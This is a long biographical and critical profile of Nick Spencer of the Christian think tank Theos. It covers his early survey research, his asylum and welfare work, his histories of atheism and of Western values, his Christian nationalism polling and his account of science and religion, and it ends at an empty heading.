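# Nick Spencer of Theos: career, books and views on artificial intelligence

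## Education, early research and career at Theos

Nick Spencer, born in 1973, is a British writer on religion and society. He is Senior Fellow at Theos, a Christian think tank in London that studies religion, politics and society, and he hosts its podcast, Reading Our Times. Most of his better-known books are histories, covering atheism, Christianity's part in Western values, and science and religion. Since 2018 he has also written about artificial intelligence, although his training is in English, history and theology. He came to the subject through an older question, what a human being is. *Nick Spencer*, a profile by St John's College, Durham, where he holds a fellowship, gives his central concern as the meeting of theological anthropology, the part of theology that asks this question, with scientific, legal and humanistic ideas of the person. Deciding whether a machine could count as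 a person requires some answer to the same question, and Spencer was working on one for a thesis about the welfare state at about the time he turned to AI.

### Research before Theos

Spencer studied English literature and history at Jesus College, Oxford, for his first degree, and then went into commercial and social research. 5x15's speaker biography, *Nick Spencer*, lists Research International, a market research company, and the Henley Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among his employers. RelBib's *Spencer, Nick 1973-*, an authority record in a German religious studies database, dates his next two posts from January 2002 to February 2007. He was research director at the London Institute for Contemporary Christianity (LICC), and researcher and writer at the Jubilee Centre in Cambridge, which applies biblical teaching to social and political questions. Both jobs were part-time, according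 to an author note reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond.

Spencer's commercial training shows in what he wrote there. LICC's 2003 project *Beyond Belief?* examined what keeps people from Christianity, much as a company might study people who do not buy its product, through interviews with forty agnostics in London and Nottingham. In *Learning to play spiritual football*, an article for an evangelical newspaper, Spencer (2004) built his account around a remark by one of them. Alan, aged 36, had said that spirituality was like football and religion like the football team. In a kick-about in the park you play when, with whom and by whatever rules you like, but a team expects you at training. Spencer found that nearly all the respondents admitted to some spiritual need, often a vague one, and nearly all wanted to meet it on their own terms. They valued tolerance above everything and would not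 tolerate anyone who lacked it, an attitude he called "totalitolerance".

LICC's *The Evangelisation of the UK* (2010) later sorted the findings into barriers and bridges. The intellectual barriers included the perceived unreliability of the Bible, the problem of pain, and the supposed warfare between science and religion. Spencer spent much of his later career disputing that last idea. Respondents thought of believers as judgemental misfits, but the believers they knew did not match that description. LICC concluded that churches would do better to help their members live well than to draw people into an institution they distrusted.

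Forty interviews are a good way to learn how people talk about a subject, but a poor way to estimate how many people hold a view. Spencer mostly used them for the first purpose. He went further when he described his respondents' spirituality as hardwired, because they were comfortable "middle England" and so could not be turning to religion out of hardship, as Marx would have it. That comfortable people feel such a need counts against the crudest version of Marx's argument, but it doesn't show that the need is innate.

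In *Asylum and Immigration*, a study for the Jubilee Centre, Spencer (2004) asked what a Christian approach to a bitter public argument would look like. He began with survey figures showing how little the public knew. People guessed on average that Britain hosted 23 per cent of the world's refugees, several times the real share. They believed that asylum seekers received £113 a week in benefits, when the figure was around £37. They also thought that 21 per cent of the population was foreign-born. Spencer called this over three times the true figure, but a Home Office paper he quoted a little earlier gave eight per cent, which would make it just over two and a half times. He was equally critical of errors on the other side, and dismissed the saying that Britain is a nation of immigrants as meaningless at best.

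In the book, Spencer then moves from the Bible to policy by identifying the intention behind an ancient law and asking what would serve that intention now. Much of the material concerns the *gerim*, the resident foreigners of Old Testament Israel, who had equal standing and duties under the law. Spencer drew ten principles from this and other texts, and admitted that they are in tension with one another. They include the unity of mankind and the reality of nationhood, which gives governments a right to safeguard borders.

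Spencer thought principles like these could rule out some policies and guide others, but could not settle much on their own. He cited the view of William Temple, the wartime Archbishop of Canterbury, that the Church as a body should not commit itself to particular policies, because these depend on technical questions of cause and effect. His test case was the scheme, abandoned in 2002, that gave asylum applicants vouchers instead of cash. He considered deterring false claims a legitimate aim, but the vouchers marked their users off from everyone else and left them poorer because shops gave no change. On asylum in general, he held that mercy should take priority over border control when the two conflict, and that a country should accept some exploitation by the dishonest rather than turn away the persecuted. He ruled out tagging applicants or housing them in prisons, but would allow accommodation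 centres if they proved secure and made decisions faster.

The ten principles would also fit a stricter policy if someone ranked them differently. Spencer bases his ranking on how often and how insistently the biblical texts command love of the stranger. Readers who don't accept the Bible's authority may still find the method useful, because it shows that the argument depends on the ranking.

The last of the early projects, *Christianity, Climate Change and Sustainable Living* (Spencer and White, 2007), appeared after he had moved. In it, Spencer and Robert White, a Cambridge geophysicist, argued that the West could not sustain its levels of consumption and production. They put the deaths caused by man-made climate change at an estimated 150,000 a year, disproportionately in low-income countries and mostly not among the people who consumed the most.

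### Theos and *Doing God*

Theos, whose name is the Greek word for God, opened on 7 November 2006. Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, and Cardinal Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, the Catholic Archbishop of Westminster, publicly backed it and wrote a joint foreword to its first report. In Theos' *Archbishops help launch new think tank* (2006), the founders named the secular bodies Demos and the Institute of Economic Affairs as their models. Paul Woolley, the first director, said that think tanks had changed the climate of opinion in the 1980s and 1990s and that Theos wanted to do the same for faith.

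Woolley asked Spencer to write that report. Its title plays on a line from 2003, when Tony Blair's spokesman told a journalist that "we don't do God". In *Doing God*, Spencer (2006) argued that religion would play a much larger part in British politics in future, and that the usual objections to this were weaker than they seemed. He examined four objections: that religious politics is inflexible, inhuman, sectarian, and inaccessible to outsiders.

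He answered the charge of inflexibility with a story about Ann Widdecombe, a Catholic convert and Conservative MP who opposed abortion. She had to decide whether to support a bill that lowered the time limit from 28 weeks to 18 but exempted cases of handicap. She calculated that the exemption covered eight per cent of abortions after the eighteenth week, and reasoned that she would not leave ninety-two people to drown because she could not reach the other eight. This is a good example of a believer compromising, though a critic could reply that she compromised only on how far to restrict abortion, not on whether to restrict it.

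Spencer thought inaccessibility was the most serious of the four objections. If a politician's reason for a law is that the Pope says so, people who do not accept the Pope's authority have no way to debate it. He largely accepted the answer of the philosopher John Rawls, who allowed religious doctrines into political debate if the people who held them also gave properly political reasons in due course. Spencer found a Christian precedent in the doctrine of accommodation, which holds that God speaks to people in language they can understand, so believers can fairly do the same for their neighbours. But he also asked who decides what counts as a reasonable reason. He noted that supporters of longer shop opening hours need only say that people should have the choice, while opponents have to produce a whole theory of family life and workers' rights. His remedy for everyone, secular or religious,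 was to "show your workings".

Spencer wanted religious groups to translate their case into the current terms of public debate and also to dispute those terms, though he recognised the tension between the two demands. This argument is probably the most durable part of the report because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

The second half depends on forecasts. Spencer expected religion's public role to grow for three reasons: churches would take on more welfare work as the state withdrew, politics would turn from wealth towards well-being, on which religions have had a lot to say, and questions of identity would become central. As evidence that religion had returned to public notice, he quoted the *Guardian*'s readers' editor, who had counted 770 stories containing the word "Christian" in 1985 and 2,341 in 2005. The count for "Muslim" rose from 408 to 2,114. These figures measure news coverage,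 which would rise if people were becoming more devout, but also if they were becoming more worried about devout people.

At the launch, Woolley went further and spoke of "a process of rapid de-secularisation". A poll that Theos published the same day did not support this. In it, 42 per cent agreed that faith was one of the world's great evils, comparable to smallpox but harder to get rid of, and 44 per cent disagreed. In Ekklesia's *Theos think tank 'gives hope to humanists'* (2006), Hanne Stinson, chief executive of the British Humanist Association, said that she was very encouraged, and that even her own organisation would not sign such a statement without qualification. Such a loaded question is a bad guide to settled opinion, but 43 per cent also did not think religion was a force for good in society. Stinson rejected the archbishops' charge that public atheism is itself an intolerant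 faith, and said that humanists wanted a level playing field.

Ekklesia, another religious think tank and in some sense a competitor, raised questions about Theos' funding and independence. The Bible Society was paying for Theos, and two church leaders had launched it. In *Who we are*, Theos says it is part of the British and Foreign Bible Society and still gets some core funding from it, with the rest coming from individual donors and charitable trusts. It takes money from government, companies and denominations only when they commission research. It also says openly that it regards Christianity as a force for good.

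Theos mainly publishes research reports, along with commentary, lectures, debates and podcasts. The reports often resemble the work Spencer did for LICC, on a larger scale. *Theos*, an entry on Smart Thinking, a site that collects think-tank research, lists a recent report on English cathedrals that combines a YouGov poll with a survey of more than 1,300 visitors and fieldwork involving 146 interviewees across six cathedrals. The entry, from Theos's twentieth year, makes the case for taking religion seriously "even in a less religious Britain". Woolley's claim of de-secularisation is no longer part of that case. Spencer's narrower claim, that religion would stay in public argument whatever happened to church attendance, has lasted better.

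### Senior Fellow, doctorate and podcast

Sources disagree about Spencer's job title at Theos. RelBib lists him as director of studies from 2006 to 2018, and Theos used that title in February 2008 when it announced that *The Times* was running an extract from Spencer and White. But at the time of *Doing Good* (Spencer, 2016), which covers the think tank's first ten years and the future of British Christianity, Theos called him its Research Director. The 5x15 biography, which mentions no book later than 2011, also uses that title. Most likely this was one job that was renamed after early 2008. According to RelBib, he became a Senior Fellow, the post he still holds, in August 2018.

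Soon afterwards, and many years after his first degree, Spencer submitted his doctoral thesis at Jesus College, Cambridge, in November 2019. *Multi-dimensional personhood and the welfare state* (Spencer, 2019) is a work of political theology, the study of how beliefs about God bear on power, law and the state. Spencer argued that British churches had worried about the welfare state since before it existed but had never given it sustained theological thought. He tried to supply some by drawing on four Christian thinkers: Temple, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, Pope John Paul II, and Rowan Williams. He based his view of what the state ought to do about welfare on an account of what human beings are. The asylum book had used Temple to mark the limits of what theology can tell a government, but in the thesis Spencer wanted something more positive from him.

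CRE's *Nick Spencer*, a speaker profile from the Christian Resources Exhibition, lists a forthcoming book on a closely related subject, *Christianity and the Future of Welfare*, due from Cambridge University Press in 2026. According to the profile, his academic positions are a fellowship of the International Society for Science and Religion, an honorary professorship in a research unit on religion and education at Lincoln Bishop University, a visiting research fellowship at St John's College, Durham, and a visiting fellowship at Goldsmiths in London. He is still based at Theos and writes mostly for readers outside universities.

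St John's College, Durham, credits Spencer with writing twelve books, editing or contributing to eight more, and writing or editing more than fifty Theos reports. His books in the early 2000s dealt with church and policy questions, and later ones include *Atheists* (2014) and *The Evolution of the West* (2016). Since 2023 he has published three on science and religion, which was also the subject of a BBC Radio 4 series he presented in 2019.

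Theos started Reading Our Times under Elizabeth Oldfield, who directed the think tank from 2011 until Chine McDonald succeeded her in January 2022. Each episode focuses on one author and one book. According to Pari Center's *Nick Spencer*, the series aims to trace the big issues of the day to their philosophical and theological roots. Its topics include meritocracy, populism, human rights, the brain and, in some episodes, AI. Guests have included the economist Thomas Piketty, the novelist Marilynne Robinson, the philosophers Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Rowan Williams.

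## Christianity, atheism and the sources of Western values

In his best-known histories, Spencer disputes a popular story that Europeans became rational, free and humane by outgrowing religion. He thinks it is wrong about how unbelief spread and where secular values came from.

### Why atheism grew

In an InsideSources article on the argument of his book *Atheists: The Origin of the Species* (2014), Spencer wrote that atheism has a "creation myth", a familiar account in which science proved the clergy wrong about the world and each discovery left less room for God. He thought this account true enough to be believable, but "not true enough to be true". He wrote that the history of atheism has a bit to do with science and rather more to do with politics.

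His explanation is that belief in God supported the power of kings and bishops in Christian Europe, so anyone who denied God also denied their right to rule. Where they ruled harshly, sceptics had reason to become outright and angry atheists, while many under milder rule stopped short of atheism. Because people in different countries were rejecting different regimes, Spencer writes of several atheisms with different tempers and aims.

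His main comparison is between France and Britain in the eighteenth century. Britain arguably had the bolder sceptics at first, including deists such as John Toland and Thomas Woolston, who attacked revealed religion, and later Edward Gibbon and David Hume. But France developed Europe's first tradition of public atheists, most of them guests at Baron d'Holbach's table, and Britain had nothing like it for another century. Spencer attributes this to the two political settlements. In France an absolute monarch and an absolute church supported each other. *The complexity of disbelief*, Smart's review of the book, adds that the French could still face torture or death for religious crimes in mid-century. Britain was more tolerant, and its tolerance had Christian defenders. Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton pursued science in God's name, and John Locke argued for toleration from the Bible.

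The comparison is useful because the two countries had much the same science, so science can't explain why only one of them produced a school of atheists. But British tolerance had limits, and an English court jailed Woolston for blasphemy in 1729.

Any two countries also differ in many ways at once, and Spencer adds two more countries to the comparison. Many American clergy backed the revolution, and the First Amendment then kept them out of official power, which left atheists with little to attack. In Russia, a brutal autocracy allied to a rigid Orthodox Church resisted reform, and atheism triumphed in 1917. The Russian case is less clear because the Soviet state promoted atheism by force, so atheism spread there partly because of the new authority as well as hatred of the old one.

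Spencer explains the New Atheism of the 2000s in the same way. After decades of fairly quiet Christianity, the American Religious Right, a more conservative papacy and violent political Islam gave atheists something to be indignant about.

In a review excerpted in The Dish's *Atheism's Creation Story* (2014), the philosopher Julian Baggini praised Spencer as the kind of sympathetic critic atheists need but found his thesis about authority debatable. For Baggini, the history of atheism is primarily about whether God exists. He is surely right that this is what atheists and believers disagree about. A reader persuaded by Hume has changed his mind about God, whatever he thinks of church authority. Spencer's evidence is better suited to explaining when unbelief becomes a public cause and how bitter it gets, and has no bearing on whether the unbelievers were right.

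### Christian roots and secular values

*The Evolution of the West* (2016) turns from unbelief to values. On its page for the book, Theos tied it to the soul-searching that followed the Brexit referendum and listed the values it covers, including democracy, dignity, the rule of law, welfare and human rights. Spencer traces them all to Christianity. According to the Sea of Faith Network, the book consists of twelve independent chapters that began as lectures, and a Church Times reviewer found it somewhat fragmented.

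"Roots" could have three meanings here. It may mean only that a value arose among Christians, which is true but not very interesting, because almost everyone in medieval and early modern Europe was a Christian, and so almost everything that arose there, including the divine right of kings, arose among Christians. It may mean that Christian belief caused the value. To show this for human dignity, a historian would have to trace how the doctrine that God made every person in his image changed what people thought they owed to strangers, and show that people acted on the doctrine instead of quoting it afterwards. Or it may mean that the value cannot last once the belief has gone, which is a claim about the future and needs different evidence.

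Spencer defends the causal claim that Christianity shaped Western values, as his subtitle, *How Christianity Has Shaped Our Values*, shows. The *Church Times* reviewer read him as making the stronger claim that law, democracy, science and the welfare state would be "unimaginable" without Christianity. That is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing how Europe would have developed with only Greek philosophy and Roman law to draw on.

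Spencer is more guarded about whether these values can last, though his sympathies are clear. Smart reports that he admires Friedrich Nietzsche for seeing that morals and metaphysics are inseparable, so nobody can discard Christian belief and simply keep Christian ethics. Spencer also quotes the atheist philosopher John Gray, who thinks the unique status of humans is hard to defend without some idea of transcendence. This is a challenge to humanists to justify their belief in dignity, not a prediction that they will abandon it, since people often hold firmly to commitments they can't justify.

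*Atheists* itself raises a problem for the causal claim. If Locke drew toleration from the Bible while the French church was backing absolute monarchy, then the same religion supported opposite kinds of state, and Christianity in general can't explain the difference. Spencer could answer with the more modest and more believable claim that Christian teaching offered arguments for liberty which only some societies were able to use.

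In 2018 Spencer debated these questions with Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, on *The Big Conversation*, a series from the Christian programme *Unbelievable?*. Pinker had just published *Enlightenment Now*, which charts long-term improvements in life expectancy, wealth and safety. According to Premier Unbelievable?'s summary, Pinker argued that science, reason and humanism, rather than religion, drive progress, and Spencer replied that science and Enlightenment values are firmly tied to the Judeo-Christian tradition. PremierPlus reports that Spencer accepted that this progress had occurred but questioned the basis for Pinker's values, arguing that equality and human dignity have deep Christian roots.

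In *Why didn’t Darwin support slavery?* (2018), an exchange released by The Big Conversation, they argued over whether Charles Darwin's opposition to slavery came from his science or from religion. Darwin wrote about the cruelty of slavery on the *Beagle* voyage, years before he arrived at natural selection, so his opposition can't have begun with his theory. His family background doesn't settle the matter for religion either, because both his grandfathers opposed slavery, and while Josiah Wedgwood was a Unitarian, Erasmus Darwin was a freethinker. Quakers and evangelicals did much of the campaigning for abolition in Britain, which supports Spencer's side, but Christians had by then lived with slavery for well over a thousand years, which suggests that something besides Christian belief had to change.

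### The Good Samaritan in politics

Spencer's next book was about the place of one part of this inheritance, the parable of the Good Samaritan, in modern politics. Jesus tells the parable when a lawyer asks him who counts as the neighbour he must love. Robbers leave a traveller half dead on the road. A priest and a Levite, both religious officials, pass by on the other side. Then a Samaritan, from a people whom Jews of the time despised, stops, bandages the man and pays an innkeeper to look after him.

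According to Theos (2017), almost every major British politician of recent years has used the parable of the Good Samaritan, from Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair to Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn. In Prospect's *From Thatcher to Corbyn*, Spencer remarked that Thatcher and Corbyn had little else in common. Thatcher used the parable to argue for private wealth and voluntary giving, pointing out that the Samaritan had money as well as good intentions. Corbyn used it to ask his party not to pass by people whom the welfare system had rejected. Hilary Benn, also of Labour, used it in 2015 to support air strikes in Syria.

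In *The Political Samaritan* (2017), Spencer set these uses beside Christian readings of the parable since antiquity. Comment's *The Politics of the Good Samaritan* counts at least seven dominant themes in his survey of that history. Reviewing the book in Church Times, Peter Selby reported that Spencer finds some truth in many readings but is certain of none, though he judges a few false, including Thatcher's individualism and Benn's case for military action.

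This position is consistent, because a text can rule out some readings without establishing a single correct one. But "false" may be too strong in Benn's case. The Samaritan arrives after the robbers have left, and the story doesn't show what he should have done if he had arrived during the attack. Rowan Williams (2017) began *The Good Samaritan*, his review of the book, with an example of the same problem. After a massacre at a Texas church, a local commentator called the armed man who shot the killer a Good Samaritan.

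In *Doing God*, Spencer had asked believers to put their political case in terms that others could debate. Politicians hardly need to translate this parable, because people who give the Bible no authority still feel its force. But it settles very little, since people who agree that they should help can still disagree about whether the help should come from taxes, charities or the air force.

In Werntz's (2018) reading of *The Political Samaritan*, Spencer still sees the survival of the Good Samaritan parable as a reason to hope that Britain is not yet post-Christian. This is thin evidence, because "Good Samaritan" has become ordinary English for a helpful stranger, and people can use the phrase without thinking of the gospel.

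### Measuring Christian nationalism

Spencer has recently tried to find out how many people believe that only Christians fully belong in Britain, a conclusion that doesn't follow from accepting that British values have Christian roots. In 2025 Theos announced a two-year project on Christian nationalism, a contested label for views that tie national identity or government to Christianity. Thomason (2026) reports in *Exploring the unique traits of British Christian nationalism* that the Ideas Workshop, a branch of George Soros' Open Society Foundations, funded the research. The polling agency RED C questioned 1,765 UK adults in April 2026, and Theos ran similar research in France, Germany, Poland, Hungary and Romania.

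Spencer published the first British results in May. Christian Today's *Many UK adults link Britishness with being Christian* explains that he defined Christian nationalism by "co-terminosity", the belief that Christianity and national identity are closely intertwined or depend on one another. The central question was whether a person must be Christian to be truly British. Seventeen per cent of adults agreed (8 per cent strongly and 9 per cent slightly), and over half disagreed. When people had to choose the most important factor from a list of twelve, only 1 per cent chose being Christian. Many more supported giving Christianity a place in public life. Forty-one per cent thought British law should be based on Christian values, and 37 per cent wanted the government to describe Britain formally as a Christian country.

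Estimates of the number of Christian nationalists depend heavily on the question asked. Spencer estimated that perhaps 1 per cent of the population hold the strongest form of the belief and between 7 and 15 per cent hold a recognisably similar one. A further 15 to 25 per cent want a looser formal tie between Christianity and public life. He warned against treating this last group as Christian nationalists and against exaggerating the total. The long-term trend is downwards. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who thought being Christian was important to being truly British fell from 32 per cent in 1995 to 19 per cent in 2023.

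Spencer also said that very few people who might be called Christian nationalists willingly use the label. Yet Rees Green, in *You need to be Christian to be British, according to 17%*, mentions a survey by Premier Christian News, published the same month, in which almost a quarter of its audience would call themselves Christian nationalists. A Christian broadcaster's audience doesn't represent the whole country, but some Christians evidently no longer consider the term an insult.

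Spencer and Yinxuan Huang published the full report, *Beyond "Christian nationalism"*, in October. "Christian nationalists don't come with a barcode," Spencer told a panel, as quoted by Thomason, so researchers have to ask a range of questions and look for patterns. Spencer and Huang used two statistical methods, which Heathershaw (2026) describes in *Beyond “Christian Nationalism”?*. Principal component analysis reduces many overlapping answers to a few underlying dimensions, and latent class analysis then sorts people into groups that tend to answer alike. Spencer and Huang identified five groups, and the Baptist Union of Great Britain's *Think tank reports findings on Christian Nationalism* gives their definitions.

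| Group | Share of sample | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Committed Separatists | 34% | Do not want Christianity to be part of Britishness, and have no strong sense of national identity |
| Cultural Separatists | 16% | Do not want Christianity to be part of Britishness, but do not want Islam or immigrant cultures to fill the space |
| Values Integrationists | 26% | Do not think one must be Christian to be British, but want recognition for Christianity's part in British values |
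| Identity Integrationists | 11% | See Christianity as fundamental to Britishness and want to defend it from perceived threats |
| Belief Integrationists | 13% | Want Christianity and Britishness to go together, mostly in order to promote the faith |

The Values Integrationists are closest to the outlook of *The Evolution of the West*. Spencer and Huang treat the Identity Integrationists as effectively Christian nationalists, and conclude that culture and identity motivate them more than faith does. The reported figures support this. Christian Today's *Immigration fears shape views of Britishness and Christianity, report finds* reports that 85 per cent of the group are very concerned about the number of asylum seekers and 70 per cent feel like strangers in their own country. By comparison, 45 per cent are very concerned about the decline of Christianity, according to Evangelicals Now's *Just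 13% of 'Christian nationalists' attend church weekly*. Unease about immigration also extends well beyond Christians. Among the largely non-religious Cultural Separatists, 62 per cent think immigration makes life harder for people already in Britain, compared with 17 per cent of Committed Separatists.

Humanists UK, which had commented on the launch of Theos twenty years earlier as the British Humanist Association, welcomed the research but rejected the conclusion. Its reply, reprinted in The Freethinker as *We can’t tackle Christian Nationalism by pretending it isn’t Christian* (2026), concentrates on the Belief Integrationists, the most observant group, 31 per cent of whom attend church weekly. Fifty-one per cent of them think one must be Christian to be truly British, three times the national figure. Two-thirds accept the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, that immigrants are replacing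 white people, compared with 37 per cent of all adults. A quarter say political violence is sometimes necessary, the highest share in any group. Humanists UK adds that the Identity Integrationists are hardly nominal Christians either, since 49 per cent definitely believe in God, compared with 30 per cent of all adults.

The critics are right on one important point, that an account of Christian nationalism is incomplete if it leaves out practising Christians. If 51 per cent of a group that makes up 13 per cent of the sample agree with the central question, they make up nearly two-fifths of everyone who agrees. Humanists UK also calculates that about half of Britain's weekly churchgoers belong to either the Belief or the Identity Integrationists, and the published shares support this. Heathershaw, a Christian who admires the report, likewise concludes that nationalist ideas and conspiracy theories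 have entered the church.

But a belief can be common among churchgoers without churchgoing being its cause. Belief Integrationists are also younger, poorer and more often male than average, and any of these might help explain a preference for strong leaders. They are also more likely to be non-white, and they support immigration while endorsing a conspiracy theory about it. They may really hold this strange combination of views, but it may also come partly from respondents who agree with whatever statement they are shown, a known problem in online surveys. The group has only about 230 people, so the percentages are uncertain by six or seven points.

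Older research fits Spencer and Huang's reading better. *Ethnic nominalism and civic religiosity*, a study of British survey data from 2008, found that churchgoers were less likely than nominal Christians to link religion with nationality, and concluded that Christianity mattered to national identity mainly as a proxy for ethnicity. That description fits the Identity Integrationists well, but not the Belief Integrationists. Surveys that follow the same people over time would be needed to tell whether their faith led them to nationalism or the other way round.

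## How science and religion have been related

In 2003, agnostics told LICC that the warfare between science and religion was one reason they kept their distance from Christianity. Their answer reflects the conflict thesis, the view that science and religion have been opponents throughout their history. Spencer has argued against this thesis since the late 2000s. He also rejects the best-known attempt to reconcile science and religion, which assigns them separate domains.

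John William Draper, an American chemist, popularised the conflict thesis in *History of the Conflict between Religion and Science* (1874). Andrew Dickson White, the first president of Cornell University, added another long polemic about twenty years later. In *Nick Spencer introduces his new book ‘Magisteria’* (2023), Spencer points out that Draper's real target was the Catholic Church. Draper largely excused Protestants, Orthodox Christians and Muslims, which suited Protestant readers worried about the Vatican.

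In *Disentangling the Histories of Science and Religion*, Ungureanu (2023) thinks even this account gets the two men wrong. Draper wanted a purer and more rational Christianity, and White blamed dogmatic theology while hoping that science and religion would go hand in hand. Both were taking the liberal side in a quarrel among Protestants. This is convincing about their intentions, but many readers took Draper's title literally, and Spencer is mostly concerned with the story they took from it.

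In 1997 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called science and religion "non-overlapping magisteria", meaning separate domains of teaching authority. Science would deal with facts about the natural world, and religion with meaning and morals. Gould hoped this would calm the American dispute over teaching creationism, but neither side fully accepted it, according to Edward Larson, a historian of that dispute, in his review of Spencer for Christianity Today, *Conflict Between Science and Religion Is Always Possible but Never Inevitable* (2023). The biologist Richard Dawkins denied that religion had authority over anything, while the geneticist Francis Collins, a Christian, held that religion does concern nature, since believers pray for the sick to recover.

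Spencer says that Gould's model "patently does not work when it comes to history", because the two domains have always overlapped. That objection is weak on its own, since Gould was describing how science and religion ought to behave and could reply that the overlaps are what he wanted to stop. Spencer's better argument is that both domains have a proper interest in human beings, so no boundary will keep them apart. People are material creatures whom science can measure, and they also care about purpose, love and eternity, which religions have always talked about.

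### From Darwin to Radio 4

Spencer came to this argument through Charles Darwin. For the bicentenary of Darwin's birth in 2009, he wrote *Darwin and God*, a religious biography, and co-wrote a report on evolution and belief in Britain. Theos' *Rescuing Darwin* (2009) calls the evidence for evolution overwhelming. It describes Darwin as caught in a crossfire between opponents of evolution and a handful of modern Darwinians who insist that evolution has killed God and purpose.

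Spencer (2020), in *Darwin's Religious Beliefs*, rightly calls Darwin an agnostic. He quotes a letter of 1879 in which Darwin said he had never been an atheist in the sense of denying God's existence. In a letter near the end of his life, Darwin also wrote of an "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. Quoted alone, that phrase makes him sound more of a believer than he was, because he went on to doubt whether anyone should trust such convictions, since the human mind developed from the minds of lower animals.

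The polling firm ComRes surveyed 2,060 adults for the Darwin project in late 2008. Earlier polls had made people choose between evolution, creationism and intelligent design, but the survey for Theos' *Rescuing Darwin* asked more than 25 questions. This was wise, because many respondents evidently had no settled view. One in three people believed that God created the world within the past 10,000 years, according to the press report in Theos' *Poll reveals public doubts over Charles Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010). Yet Evangelical Alliance's *Science, creation and evolution* records that only 17 per cent chose young-earth creationism when they had to pick one of four positions.

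Spencer widened the subject in *The Secret History of Science and Religion*, a three-part series that BBC Radio 4 broadcast from 21 June 2019. He set out its main claim in an article for the Religion Media Centre. Science has to treat a human being as an "it", a something, and medicine depends on this. In *Science and religion*, Spencer argues that trouble starts when people add that a human being is only a something, "nothing but" a machine, a monkey or a bundle of impulses. Religious people have then defended the view that a human being is someone, and have sometimes gone too far by denying that a human being is also a something.

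A Theos report published the following month gives this some support from present-day opinion. In *Report preview*, Spencer (2019) found that more people object to the evolution of humans than to evolution in general. If the main difficulty were the age of the earth or the wording of Genesis, about as many people should object to one as to the other.

### The argument of *Magisteria*

*Magisteria* (2023) covers the history of science and religion from the ancient world to artificial intelligence. Spencer first argues that the two histories are entangled, giving examples of both help and hindrance. Protestants in the early seventeenth century, for instance, held that the Fall had damaged human reason as well as human morals. They concluded that people could not expect to discover the truth about nature by thought alone and had to test and experiment. Spencer links Francis Bacon's method to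 this belief. He thus goes beyond the familiar claim that many early scientists were Christians by describing what a Christian doctrine contributed to science.

Religion also hindered science. The Catholic Church threatened Galileo with torture and banned the teaching of heliocentrism, the theory that the earth goes round the sun, for nearly two hundred years. Some events both hindered and helped science. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, many of which seemed to limit God's power. Like the historian Pierre Duhem, Spencer thinks the condemnation also freed natural philosophers from Aristotle's fixed categories.

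Academic historians usually conclude only that the relationship between science and religion is complex. Spencer goes further and claims that the disputes keep returning to two questions: what a human being is, and who has the authority to say. Until about 1600 the question of authority mattered more, since few people imagined that the study of nature could cast doubt on the soul. After that, the question of what a human being is became more important. The two questions came together in the later nineteenth century, when science became a profession and Darwin argued that humans descended from other animals. The idea that science and religion were at war took hold in the same period.

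Conflict is therefore always possible, because both sides have a stake in the human being. But it is "only potential, not inevitable", since it depends on how people interpret the science. *Religion v Science*, a review by the historian Christopher Harding in Engelsberg Ideas, gives a good example from the book. In the eighteenth century, Julien Offray de La Mettrie and David Hartley both explained the mind as a physical mechanism. La Mettrie was an atheist, while Hartley was a devout Christian who thought the mechanism was God's way of making people moral and spiritual.

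Galileo's case fits Spencer's question of authority well. The Church had just recommitted itself to its own reading of scripture against the Protestants, and an astronomer was telling it to read differently. The case fits the human question badly, because Spencer says that almost nobody at the time thought moving the earth from the centre demoted humanity. Wootton (2023), in *The age-old debate continues*, is sure that Spencer is wrong, and quotes Pascal's terror at the silence of infinite space. If Wootton is right, the episode fits Spencer's theory better than Spencer thinks. Larson credits Spencer with "mixed success" in finding the human question under every encounter. Spencer sensibly allows that some disputes were simply about evidence or the reading of a text, but this makes his theory hard to refute.

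Wootton mainly objects that Spencer reduces religion to a concern with meaning and transcendence. Judaism, Christianity and Islam also claim that God has acted in history. Anyone who believes that nature never departs from its laws has to reject the resurrection, whatever they think about human dignity. Wootton adds that faith suffered most from historians and philosophers, who doubted that Moses wrote the first books of the Bible and that any testimony could establish a miracle. In *The God in the Machine*, Rey partly agrees about Britain. He ranks *Essays and Reviews* (1860), which brought historical criticism of the Bible to a wide public, as a graver challenge to faith there than Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

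This objection is valid, because a dispute over whether miracles happen is about what the world is like, and neither of Spencer's two questions covers that. Ungureanu similarly says that Spencer never adequately explains why scientists stopped referring to God in their work. Harding is more generous, and finds in the book an account of how the rule of looking only for natural causes became, for some people, the belief that nature is all there is. The theologian Keith Ward, reviewing the book for Church Times, had no such reservations and thought it deserved to become a canonical text.

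### The Oxford debate of 1860

Spencer's theory works best for the meeting at Oxford in June 1860, seven months after the *Origin* appeared. In the usual version, Samuel Wilberforce, the Bishop of Oxford, asked the biologist Thomas Huxley whether he was descended from an ape on his grandfather's or his grandmother's side, and Huxley soundly defeated him. Historians long had only brief newspaper notices and gossipy letters to rely on, until a much fuller report in a local paper, the *Oxford Chronicle*, was found during digitisation in 2017.

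Spencer (2019), in *The uncharted history of science and religion*, draws three lessons from the 1860 Oxford debate between Wilberforce and Huxley. First, Wilberforce argued mainly from "the principles of inductive science, philosophy, or logic", in the paper's words, and Darwin himself thought the bishop's review of the *Origin* "uncommonly clever". Second, the debate was also a contest over status. Huxley belonged to a new class of professional scientists who were pushing aside the clergymen-naturalists, and he objected to authority earned in another field. Third, Wilberforce called it "a most degrading assumption" that man, who shared the highest attributes of God, had developed from the lowest forms of life.

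Both of Spencer's questions are present. They also explain why the audience at Oxford went straight to human evolution, even though Darwin had avoided the subject in the *Origin* and did not publish *The Descent of Man* until 1871.

The theory explains less about who was right. Spencer concedes that Wilberforce was on the wrong side of history, but neither the contest over status nor the worry about dignity explains why evolution won, and evidence had a good deal to do with that. Wilberforce's last objection was also religious. He thought human descent from animals was degrading because he believed that humans resemble God. So the episode did involve a real clash between religious doctrine and evolutionary theory, though a narrower one than in the legend. Spencer thinks one reporter's account settles the argument over what was said, but a single account, however full, can't quite do that.

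### What people disagree about now

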